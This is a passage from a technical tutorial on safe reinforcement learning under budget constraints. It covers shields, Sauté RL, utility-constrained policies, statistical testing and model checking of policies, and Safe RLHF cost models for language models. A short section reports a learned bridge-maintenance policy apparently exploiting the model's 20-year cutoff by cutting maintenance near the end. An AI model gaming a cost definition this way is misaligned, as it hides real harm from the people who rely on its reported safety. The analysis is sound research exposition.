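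The agent also deletes a step and ends the episode when the step leads to a state in which it has already deleted every action. Suppose a corridor ends in a room where all four actions do damage. The agent may have to suffer damage four times to learn this. The next time it enters the room, it deletes the step that led there, so the deletions spread back along the corridor without further damage.

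An ordinary learner that treats damage as a penalty averages it with the other rewards. A penalty of 100 with a 1% chance lowers the average reward by only 1, which a large enough reward can offset. Barrier learning keeps the worst outcome instead of the average. The agent can still use an ordinary method to choose among the actions that barrier learning has not ruled out.

The experiment used a small maze in which reaching the goal earned 10 and hitting a wall was a violation. It compared 1,000 barrier-learning agents with 1,000 agents that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action, and received a reward of minus infinity for hitting a wall. Both groups learned to reach the goal at a similar speed. The barrier agents' violations levelled off, but the Q-learning agents kept hitting walls because they took a random action one step in ten, regardless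 of its value. In the maze's narrow corridor, where two of the four actions hit a wall, this gave them about a 5% chance of a violation at every step.

The barrier agents still had violations before the curve levelled off. Each violation deletes a state-action pair, so there can be no more violations than pairs. That still allows up to 400 violations in a model with 100 states and four actions. An action that rarely does damage may cause its first violation only after millions of uses.

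### Why exploration needs prior knowledge

A better algorithm could not reduce the violations to zero without more information. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. In one possible world only the left button does damage, and in another only the right one does. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart before its first press, so it must press the left button with the same probability *q* in both. It then does damage with probability *q* in the first world and 1 − *q* in the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so no policy is safe with probability one in both worlds.

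If the agent has a third option that it knows to be harmless, such as pressing nothing, it can comply, but only by never learning what the buttons do. With a positive budget, it can test the buttons as long as it has at least one unit left, provided it knows that each press does at most one unit of damage and that it can stop at any time. Once the budget is gone, it may use only actions it knows to be harmless, and even a thousand harmless presses of a button don't prove that the next one will be harmless.

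The learner therefore needs some prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues' method, which avoids violating an expected constraint during learning, starts from a policy known to satisfy that constraint. Sootla and colleagues note that other safe learning methods also assume an initial safe policy or partial knowledge of the model.

### Shields

A *shield* is a program that removes any action that could lead to a violation, both during and after training. If the designer knows the minimal budgets, the shield allows an agent with remaining budget *k* to take only actions whose minimal budget is at most *k*. The agent can use any learning method to choose among the allowed actions.

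Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend shields to limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Their method first calculates β(*s*), the lowest probability of entering an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state *s*. The agent then carries a risk allowance *q*, which starts at the permitted probability *p*. When it takes action *a*, it assigns an allowance $q_{s'}$ to each possible next state, subject to

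$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{s'}\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{s'}\ge\beta(s').$$

Suppose the allowance is 5%, and an action leads to one state with probability 0.1 and to another with probability 0.9. If the agent can avoid all risk in the second state, it can assign an allowance of 50% to the first and 0 to the second. If the lowest achievable risk in the first state were 60%, the agent could not take this action with probability 1, but it might be able to randomize between this action and a safer one.

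Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses from the current state and allowance in this way meets the limit, even an untrained one. With *p* = 0, the method permits an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding danger after every possible outcome. This is almost the same as the original shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018.

The designer has to know the *safety dynamics*, meaning the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rewards. For the warehouse robot's shield, the designer needs to know where the robot can slide, but not what each delivery is worth. For a probability-one limit, the designer only needs to know which transitions are possible, not their probabilities.

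When probabilities matter, calculation errors can make a shield too permissive. Value iteration, the usual way to calculate β, starts from zero risk for the safe states and approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that give a guaranteed upper bound on the risk. These variants do not help if the model omits a dangerous transition.

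### Policies that give every action a chance

Another reason neural-network policies need such a filter is that most of them give every action a positive probability. If some sequence of actions could break the limit, such a policy has a positive probability of breaking it and so can't satisfy the limit with probability one.

For a finite list of actions, the network usually gives each action a score $v_a$, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

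$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{v_{a'}}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so no action has probability zero. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, the network usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, which gives every range of values a positive probability.

Training can make violations rare under a softmax policy, but it cannot rule out actions whose minimal budget exceeds the budget left. If an unsafe action's score is 10 below that of the only safe one, the agent takes the unsafe action with a probability of about 0.0045% at each step, or about 4.4% over 1,000 steps. If the difference is 20, the agent takes the unsafe action in about one of every 500,000 runs of that length.

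With a Gaussian policy, the risk can be much greater. If the highest safe torque is three standard deviations above the mean, the agent exceeds it on only 0.135% of steps, but it does so at least once in 74% of 1,000-step runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning method, squeezes the Gaussian into a fixed range, but the agent can still choose an unsafe action if part of that range is unsafe in some states.

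To meet the constraint, the program removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the third is unsafe, the first two become 2/3 and 1/3. With a Gaussian policy, the program can redraw until the action is safe, or move the action to the nearest safe value. Which actions are safe depends on the state and the remaining budget, so the program needs minimal budgets or an equivalent test of safety.

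A designer can also turn off the randomness after training, so that the agent always takes the action with the highest score. In principle this does not reduce performance, since an agent that tracks an almost-sure budget never needs to randomise. Turning off the randomness prevents violations caused by randomly drawing an unsafe action, but the network may still give an unsafe action the highest score.

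### Sauté RL: a penalty once the budget is spent

Sauté RL works without a model or a list of safe actions. The network receives the remaining budget *z* as an additional input, and the reward changes once the budget is overspent:

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a), & z\ge 0,\\ -n, & z<0.\end{cases}$$

Here *n* is a penalty that the designer chooses. Sootla and colleagues implement this as a wrapper around the simulated environment, so an existing learning algorithm can train on it unchanged. In their experiments, they divide the remaining budget by the original one, so *z* starts at 1.

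If the penalty *n* for exceeding the budget is infinite, any policy with a positive probability of exceeding it has an expected reward of minus infinity. An optimal policy with a finite expected reward therefore stays within budget almost surely, and no other policy that does so has a higher expected reward. Sootla and colleagues prove that the penalized and constrained problems are equivalent in this sense.

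In practice the penalty *n* has to be finite. The optimal values provably approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as *n* grows, but a policy that is optimal for a particular *n* may still take risks. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward of 1 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the budget, and the penalties after a breach add up to 200. The expected penalty is 0.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. Only a total penalty above 1,000 would deter it. If the chance were one in a million, the total would have to exceed a million.

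If a finite model has a compliant policy, some finite *n* is large enough. How large *n* must be depends on how rare a breach can be, so the designer again needs to know about the smallest probabilities.

Sauté RL also does nothing to prevent violations during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. The agent learns about the penalty by exceeding the budget, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

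### What the test runs showed

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs, or 25 for one of the slower methods. In the first task, a motor swings a pendulum upright. The reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, but the pendulum incurs a cost whenever it is between 25 degrees on one side of upright and 75 degrees on the other. Each step spent upright adds 0.5 to the total cost, so the budget of 30 allows only 60 such steps.

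When Sauté RL was applied to the standard algorithms SAC, PPO and TRPO, no test run exceeded the budget. Some runs exceeded it under the Lagrangian versions of these algorithms, which adjust the weight of a penalty on mean cost, and under constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the estimated mean cost at every update. Sauté RL also kept two model-based methods within budget, but they lost some reward.

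Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but a few hundred runs without a violation cannot establish that. A policy that draws its torque from a Gaussian would also have some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of staying in the costly zone too long.

The second task is to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely. They pursued reward at high cost from some starting positions and kept the cost low from others. A few runs resembled those of unconstrained TRPO. A limit on the mean can therefore permit very uneven results even when transitions are deterministic, as they are in this simulator.

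The next comparison includes Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid a region, and Point Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a robot must reach a goal near a hazard. The figures come from training data, not from the separate test runs.

| Method | Reacher, budget 10: mean cost | Reacher: 99th percentile | Point Goal, budget 20: mean cost | Point Goal: 90th percentile | Point Goal: 99th percentile |
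|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| CVaR version of TRPO | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In Point Goal, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO kept their mean cost below 20, but at least one run in ten had a cost of 52 or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods because the budget was close to the unconstrained method's mean cost, so a limit on the mean required almost no change in behavior. In Reacher, none of the Lagrangian methods had converged.

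Sauté TRPO gave up little reward for its lower costs. Its average reward in Point Goal was 2.77, compared with 2.96 for Lagrangian TRPO. However, a few of its test runs in Safety Gym still exceeded the budget, and a few earned very little reward. In training, a few runs also had high costs. At least 99% of the Point Goal runs had no cost, so the mean cost of 0.19 comes from at most 1% of runs, whose costs must have averaged about 19 or more.

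The robots in Safety Gym have 46 or 56 inputs, including distance measurements, compared with three for the single pendulum. Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of the hazard, instead of placing it at random as other versions do, to avoid situations in which no policy could satisfy the constraint.

The CVaR version of TRPO limits the mean cost of the worst 1% of runs and is meant to approximate an almost-sure limit. In Point Goal it reduced the mean cost to 0.93, but the 99th percentile was 33. The worst 1% of runs therefore cost at least 33 on average, above the budget of 20, so the method did not meet its constraint. The result reflects the difficulty of learning from the worst 1% of runs more than it reflects what a CVaR constraint would permit.

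### How much the penalty and the budget input matter

The double pendulum also served to test different penalties, again with a budget of 40.

| Penalty *n* | Mean reward | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

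Even with *n* = 0, at least 95% of runs stayed within budget. The penalty replaces the reward, so an agent that overspends earns nothing for the rest of the run, which still discourages overspending. Raising *n* from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but such runs became more frequent again at 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward per step is between 0 and 1. A very large penalty, which the theory calls for when breaches are rare, can therefore make learning worse.

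They also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the changed reward, the agent behaved like unconstrained TRPO. Without the remaining budget as an input, it stayed well below the limit but collected much less reward, apparently because it could not tell how much of the budget was left.

In the single pendulum, removing the budget input made little difference. All runs started from nearly the same position, so each had used almost the same amount of its budget by a given step, as in the left–right example where damage is certain. A designer who tested only on the single pendulum could wrongly conclude that the budget input is unnecessary.

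Because the policy takes the budget as an input, the operator can also choose the budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the limit. Training with a random budget between 5 and 100 in each run improved compliance.

### Penalising the size of the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that Sauté's penalty is the same for small and large excesses. An agent that reduces its overspending from 20 units to 2 may see no improvement in its reward, so it gets little guidance on how to return to the budget. Their method, *utility-constrained policies* (UCP), limits the mean excess instead. If *C* is the total cost of a run and *B* the budget, the constraint is

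$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-B,\,0)\big]\le 0 .$$

Because the excess is never negative, this is equivalent to an almost-sure budget, but each reduction in the excess now brings the agent closer to meeting the budget.

UCP adjusts a multiplier on the mean excess, just as a Lagrangian method does for the mean cost. It trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future costs, since the mean alone does not determine the excess. In practice, it allows a small positive mean excess. If the limit were zero, no policy could be below it, so the multiplier could rise but never fall.

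Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested several variants in CarGoal1, a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The benchmark's usual criterion is a mean cost of at most 25. They also report how often the cost of a run exceeded 25 and by how much, based on 1,000 runs for each of five seeds.

| What the method limits | Remaining budget as an input | Mean return | Mean cost | Runs over 25 | Mean cost of those runs |
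|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Mean cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Mean cost | Yes, random budgets in training | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean excess | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean excess | Yes, random budgets in training (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All five variants pass the benchmark's test on mean cost. The first has a mean of 19.2, well below the limit of 25, but 29% of its runs exceed the limit, and those runs cost almost twice the limit on average. Someone who saw only the mean could not tell this variant from a policy that costs 19.2 in every run.

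Adding the remaining budget to the input did not reduce the number of runs over the limit while the method still constrained the mean. Limiting the excess for a single budget instead reduced the share of runs over the limit to 0.7%, but it also lowered the return by about a fifth. UCP recovered about half of that loss by training with random budgets, but 9.4% of its runs exceeded 25. Its constraint matches an almost-sure budget in theory, but the learned policy still falls well short of meeting one.

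How the agent tracks its remaining budget also matters. Some versions of the theory discount future costs, which means dividing the remaining budget by γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, an untouched budget of 25 grows to about 3,800 after 500 steps, so the network's inputs span a huge range. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that tracking the budget without discounting worked much better. Sootla and colleagues had also done this in their experiments.

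Sauté RL was not designed for several budgets, but UCP can handle them by using a separate count, cost prediction and penalty weight for each type of cost. In CarGoal2, a harder task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate budgets of 15 for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. The agent earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, whereas UCP with a single combined budget earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

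Other successors change how or where the agent learns. Simmer, which Sootla and others proposed later in 2022, varies the budget in stages during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to determine which actions are safe in offline learning. An offline agent learns from recorded data, so it causes no new violations while it trains, but the data may lack a rare harmful transition and the agent cannot collect more to look for it. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies Sauté's budget count to a language model while it generates text.

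## Testing whether a policy meets its constraint

Training can produce a policy that violates its constraint, so a designer has to test the policy before using it. The designer estimates the mean cost for an expected constraint and counts the runs that break the limit for a chance constraint. Test runs can show that a policy violates a constraint that must hold with probability one, but no number of runs can show that the policy meets it.

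### Estimating a mean cost

Suppose the cost of a run always lies between 0 and *M*, and *n* independent test runs have an average cost of $\hat C$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\ \le\ \hat C+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A confidence of 95% means that the method gives a wrong bound in at most 5% of tests. With *M* = 1, reducing the added term to 0.01 takes about 15,000 runs, and halving it takes four times as many. If the limit is 0.5 and the test average is 0.48, the policy passes, because the bound on its mean cost is 0.49. A test average of 0.495 would be inconclusive, because the bound would be 0.505.

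*M* is the highest cost a run could have, not the highest cost observed in the test. If a run has 1,000 steps that each cost up to 1, bounding the mean cost to within one unit takes 1.5 million runs.

Textbook formulas seem to need far fewer runs because they use the spread of costs in the test instead of *M*. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) shows that they can fail when an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 is large enough to dominate the mean. A test of 500 runs misses this outcome 61% of the time and then puts the mean far too low. The textbook 95% interval contained the true mean in only about 39% of tests.

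When the tester only needs to know whether each run breaks the limit, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of violations. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with this interval and 18,445 with Hoeffding's inequality.

For costs of any size, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers the whole distribution of costs. With 18,445 test runs, the share of runs that exceed a given cost is within one percentage point of the true probability, for all costs at once. The same runs can therefore test both the mean cost and a chance constraint at every budget. The resulting interval for the mean is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

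### Fixing the policy and the number of runs in advance

These bounds assume that the tester chooses the policy before drawing the test runs. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), which certifies a learned controller with Hoeffding's inequality, requires test episodes independent of both training and model selection.

Suppose a designer tests 20 policies on 100 runs each, and every policy has a 3% chance of exceeding its budget on each run. Each policy has about a 5% chance of staying within budget on all 100 runs, so the chance that at least one does is 62%. If the designer picks that policy, its clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. Testing it again on new runs removes this selection bias.

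It is also a mistake to recalculate an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. The same runs determine both the average and the width of the interval, so an unlucky sample can make a wrong answer look precise. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that can stop automatically when estimating probabilities, but only two used a sound method.

If a policy has several constraints, the tester can use the same runs for all of them but has to divide the permitted probability of error among them, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. With five constraints and an overall confidence of 95%, each needs a confidence of 99%. The first example would then need about 23,000 runs instead of 15,000.

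### What a clean record shows

If a policy exceeds its budget with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound after *n* clean runs:

$$p\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/n}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
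| 3 million | One in a million |

The bound never reaches zero, but a single run over budget refutes a claim that the policy stays within budget with probability one.

For each policy that Sootla and colleagues call safe with probability one, 100 runs without a breach are compatible with a breach probability of 3%. Pooling the runs of five policies gives 500 runs without a breach and lowers the bound to 0.6%, but this bound applies to the average breach probability of the five. One policy could still breach the budget in 3% of its runs if the other four never did. At the airport with 500 landings a day, a breach probability of 0.6% would mean three failures a day.

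A chance constraint is easier to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs exceed the budget, a tester needs 299 runs without a breach, or 473 with no more than one. But a policy with a true breach probability of 0.9% has only a 7% chance of passing the 299-run test. A test would need about 27,000 runs to give that policy an even chance of passing. A designer who wants a short test therefore needs a policy well within the limit.

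### When one long run is enough

If a stationary policy has a single recurrent class, almost every run has the same long-run average cost, so one long run is enough to test both the expected and the sample-path average constraint. How long the run must be depends on how quickly the policy *mixes*, meaning how soon the current state stops depending on earlier ones. For the reopening factory that changes state on one step in 1,000, an average over 100,000 steps is about as accurate as an average over 100 tosses of a fair coin.

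A tester can look for slow mixing by dividing the run into long blocks and comparing their averages. If the averages differ widely, the run is too short. Similar averages don't guarantee that the run is long enough, because it may have stayed in one part of the model.

If a policy has several recurrent classes, a tester who follows a single run sees only the class in which it settles. In the auction for a sealed lot, 70% of runs end up with the steady machine, which costs 0.4 per step, and 30% with the heavy one, which costs 0.6 and breaks the limit of 0.5. A tester who follows one run for a million steps therefore gets an average of 0.4 or 0.6, not the expected average of 0.46, and seven testers in ten would see no sign that the policy can break the limit. Extending the run to a billion steps would not help, but a tester who did ten separate runs would have a 97% chance of seeing the heavy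 machine at least once.

The tester therefore needs many runs, each long enough to settle. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule for deciding when a run has settled. Suppose a run keeps revisiting a small set of states, and every possible transition in the model has a probability of at least 0.01. If one of those states had a transition out of the set, the run would miss it 500 times in a row with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. After 500 visits to each state, the tester can therefore be 99% confident that the run will never leave. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the same confidence takes about five million visits to each state.

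A run may pass through several such sets before it settles, so the rule requires more visits each time a new set appears. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) adds up the visits over all simulations, so each run can be shorter.

Once a run has settled in a class, the tester can estimate that class's average cost. For the expected constraint, the tester averages these estimates over many runs. For the sample-path constraint, each run either passes or fails, and the table of clean runs applies. A high average at step one million does not disprove compliance unless the tester has evidence that the run has settled in a class whose average is over the limit.

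### What a proof can add

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) argues that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures and that safety-critical uses need formal verification. For a finite model with known transition probabilities, *probabilistic model checking* can calculate the exact probability of a breach. A model checker starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, a process with no choices left, and the model checker solves a system of equations to find the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

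Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied this method to a neural-network policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. The policy has a budget of ten units every four years for repairs and replacements. The model blocks any action that costs more than the remaining budget, so overspending is impossible. Gross calculated a 1.17-in-a-million probability that the policy ever uses up the whole budget. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, but this policy can reach only 27,033 of the states relevant to the question, and the calculation took less than a minute.

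A tester who simulated 100,000 runs would have had an 89% chance of never seeing an empty budget. If the constraint required some money to remain at all times, the policy would violate it even if no test run had emptied the budget.

If the full model is small enough, a model checker can also find the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses this minimum as a benchmark. In Gross's model, the learned policy lets a bridge fail with a probability of 3.55%, while the lowest achievable probability is zero. An almost-sure constraint against bridge failure can therefore be met in this model, but the learned policy does not meet it.

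For continuous states, such as positions and speeds, a designer can use *reachability analysis*. It takes the set of possible starting states and calculates, for each step, a set certain to contain every state the system could reach. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no run can enter it. To prove that a policy stays within a budget, the designer includes the remaining budget in the state and treats negative values as unsafe.

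The calculated sets include states that the system cannot reach, and this error grows with the number of steps, so the analysis may fail to prove that a safe policy is safe. Most of the tools that Marzari and colleagues list avoid this problem by checking one decision at a time. They can show, for example, that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a given range. But a policy that passes this check at every step may still accumulate too much cost over a whole run.

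Policies with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent neural network carries an internal state from step to step, and a proof would have to cover every internal state that could arise. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the probability of a violation by sampling, so it has the same limits as testing. A policy whose only memory is its remaining budget avoids this difficulty, because the budget can be part of the model's state.

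### When the model is slightly wrong

A proof applies to the model, and a tiny error in the model can matter a great deal. Suppose a machine starts out working, breaks with probability ε at each step, and, once broken, is repaired with probability *r* at each step. The cost per step is 0 while the machine works and 1 while it is broken. If ε is positive, the long-run average cost is ε/(ε + *r*).

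| Chance of repair per step, *r* | Long-run average cost if ε = 0 | Long-run average cost if ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine meets an almost-sure budget of zero in all three cases when ε = 0, but violates it in all three when ε = 10⁻⁹. Any nonzero chance of a breakdown, however small, can therefore change whether the constraint holds with probability one.

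The long-run average is less fragile when the model is unichain, which it is whenever *r* is positive. The average then changes continuously with ε, although it can change very steeply if repairs are rare. If *r* and ε are both zero, the model is multichain, because the machine never leaves the state it starts in. If *r* stays at zero, any positive ε makes the average for a machine that starts out working jump from 0 to 1, because the machine almost surely breaks eventually. That can take a long time, though, since with ε = 10⁻⁹ the machine has only a 0.1% chance of breaking in its first million steps. A designer who knows how long the machine will be used should also calculate the expected cost over that period.

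Modellers often set small probabilities to zero for convenience. In another 2026 study with COOL-MC, Gross checked a policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire within days. The policy could reach 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. The model assumes daily demand follows a Poisson distribution but cuts it off at 20 units, so a blood bank holding 21 units could never run out in a day. Without the cut-off, demand would use up all 21 on about one Wednesday in 10,000.

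One way to allow for such errors is to prove that the policy complies in every model that fits the data. Lu and Yi do this for chance constraints. They sample each state-action pair and consider all transition probabilities reasonably consistent with the samples, including models that allow states not seen in them. They then work backwards to calculate the highest breach probability under any of these models. The bound holds for all policies in a class fixed in advance, so the designer may choose among them after seeing the data. If no policy is certain enough to comply, the method returns "unresolved".

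The number of samples this caution requires grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which a policy stays below the permitted probability. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of one percentage point, certifying a policy takes about a million samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method also cannot certify that a policy meets a permitted probability of zero if a state that has never appeared in the data could lead to a breach.

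### When the cost signal is wrong

Tests and proofs both use the cost as the designer defined it, so neither can reveal harm that the definition leaves out. Gross's bridge model ends after 20 years, so a bridge that fails in year 21 counts as a success. To check whether the policy exploited this cutoff, Gross altered the policy's input so that every year appeared to be one of the final four. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy does less maintenance near the end.

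The model also assumes that inspectors' ratings are accurate. Gross cites studies in which inspectors' ratings of the same component differed by several points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings are too high, a policy can meet every limit on recorded condition while the bridges are unsafe. Detecting this requires measuring the harm separately.

### What to ask for in a report

Anyone judging a claim that a policy is safe should ask for the following:

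- **The costs of individual runs.** As in the CarGoal1 tests, a mean well under the limit can hide many runs over it. A histogram or a list of percentiles would show them. Sootla and colleagues give box plots with outliers for this reason.
- **The worst run and the number of runs.** After 1,000 independent runs, a reader can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future runs will cost more than the worst one. After 25 runs, the figure is 11%. Results from different training seeds should appear separately, because only one of those policies may go into use.
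- **The starting states.** The bounds apply only to runs that start in the same way as the test runs. This matters most in multichain models, where the starting state can determine the class in which a run settles.
- **Violations during training.** A safe final policy may have done a great deal of damage while learning. The report should give the strong violation, as *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) does, and not only the signed total. If all training took place in a simulator, the report should say so.

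## A case in practice: safety constraints on language models

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the CMDP version of this process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new token is just added to the text. A run is one response, which ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a maximum length. The only randomness is in the prompts users send and the model's choice of tokens.

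Because every response ends, a limit on harm applies to the response's total cost rather than to a long-run average. The state also contains the whole history, so a policy that sees only the current state can, in principle, work out how much of a budget the response has already used. The agent in the left–right example could not do this.

The cost is difficult to specify because nobody has a formula for the harm in a paragraph of text. Developers therefore train a second network, the *cost model*, to score harm.

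### How a cost model scores harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then compared responses to the same prompt, once for each quality. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model.

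If a response has cost *C*, training fits the scores so that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{A is more harmful than B})=\sigma(C_A-C_B),\qquad \mathbb{P}(\text{labelled harmful})=\sigma(C),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A score of 0 therefore means an even chance that a crowdworker would call the response harmful. A score of 3 means about a 95% chance, and a score of −3 about a 5% chance.

Over three rounds of training, the cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of test responses as safe or harmful. They agreed with people about which of two responses was more harmful about three-quarters of the time. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time, so some of the errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as harm.

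### Safe RLHF limits the mean

Dai and colleagues first write down the constraint that every response to every prompt must have a cost of at most 0. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. In fact, no model that samples from an unfiltered softmax can meet it if any harmful text exists. Dai and colleagues replace it with a limit on the mean over prompts and responses:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0,$$

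where *R* is the score for helpfulness and *d* is a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. This is an expected budget constraint.

Training uses a primal-dual method, with a Lagrange multiplier λ on the mean cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to images. It estimates the mean cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores and updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

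Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B.

The mean can still hide a harmful response. In this invented example, two models answer the same four prompts.

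| Prompt | Cost of model A's response | Cost of model B's response |
|---|---|---|
| Give me a recipe for bread | −6 | −2 |
| Summarise this article | −5 | −2 |
| Explain how vaccines work | −5 | −2 |
| Tell me how to poison a neighbour | +8 | −2 |
| **Mean** | **−2** | **−2** |

Both models meet a limit of 0 on the mean score. Model A does so even though it almost certainly explains how to poison someone. The score for that harmful response could rise to 16 before the mean reached the limit.

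The scale of the scores makes this a poor exchange. Lowering the article summary's score from −5 to −11 reduces its estimated chance of being harmful from 0.7% to 0.002%, which makes little practical difference. Yet it allows another response's score to rise by 6 points, for example from −3 to +3, which raises that response's estimated chance of harm from 5% to 95%. A very negative score mostly reflects the cost model's confidence that a response is safe, not a benefit that could make up for harm elsewhere.

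The limit on the mean remains common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the standard constrained objective for RLHF.

### Penalising each unsafe response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces the cost *C* with max(*C*, 0), so a safe response counts as zero however low its cost. In the example, model A then has a mean penalty of 2 and model B has none.

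As with UCP's limit on the mean excess, limiting this mean to zero is equivalent to the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues set aside.

At each update, RePO divides a batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones to maximize helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones to maximize helpfulness minus λ times cost. Since the mean excess is never negative, λ never decreases, so Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control.

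One experiment started with a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the mean did not reduce the number of unsafe responses, but training with RePO did. Another experiment compared complete methods starting from Alpaca-7B. One of the baselines, SACPO, also limits the mean, but it learns directly from preference data, for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

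| Method | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
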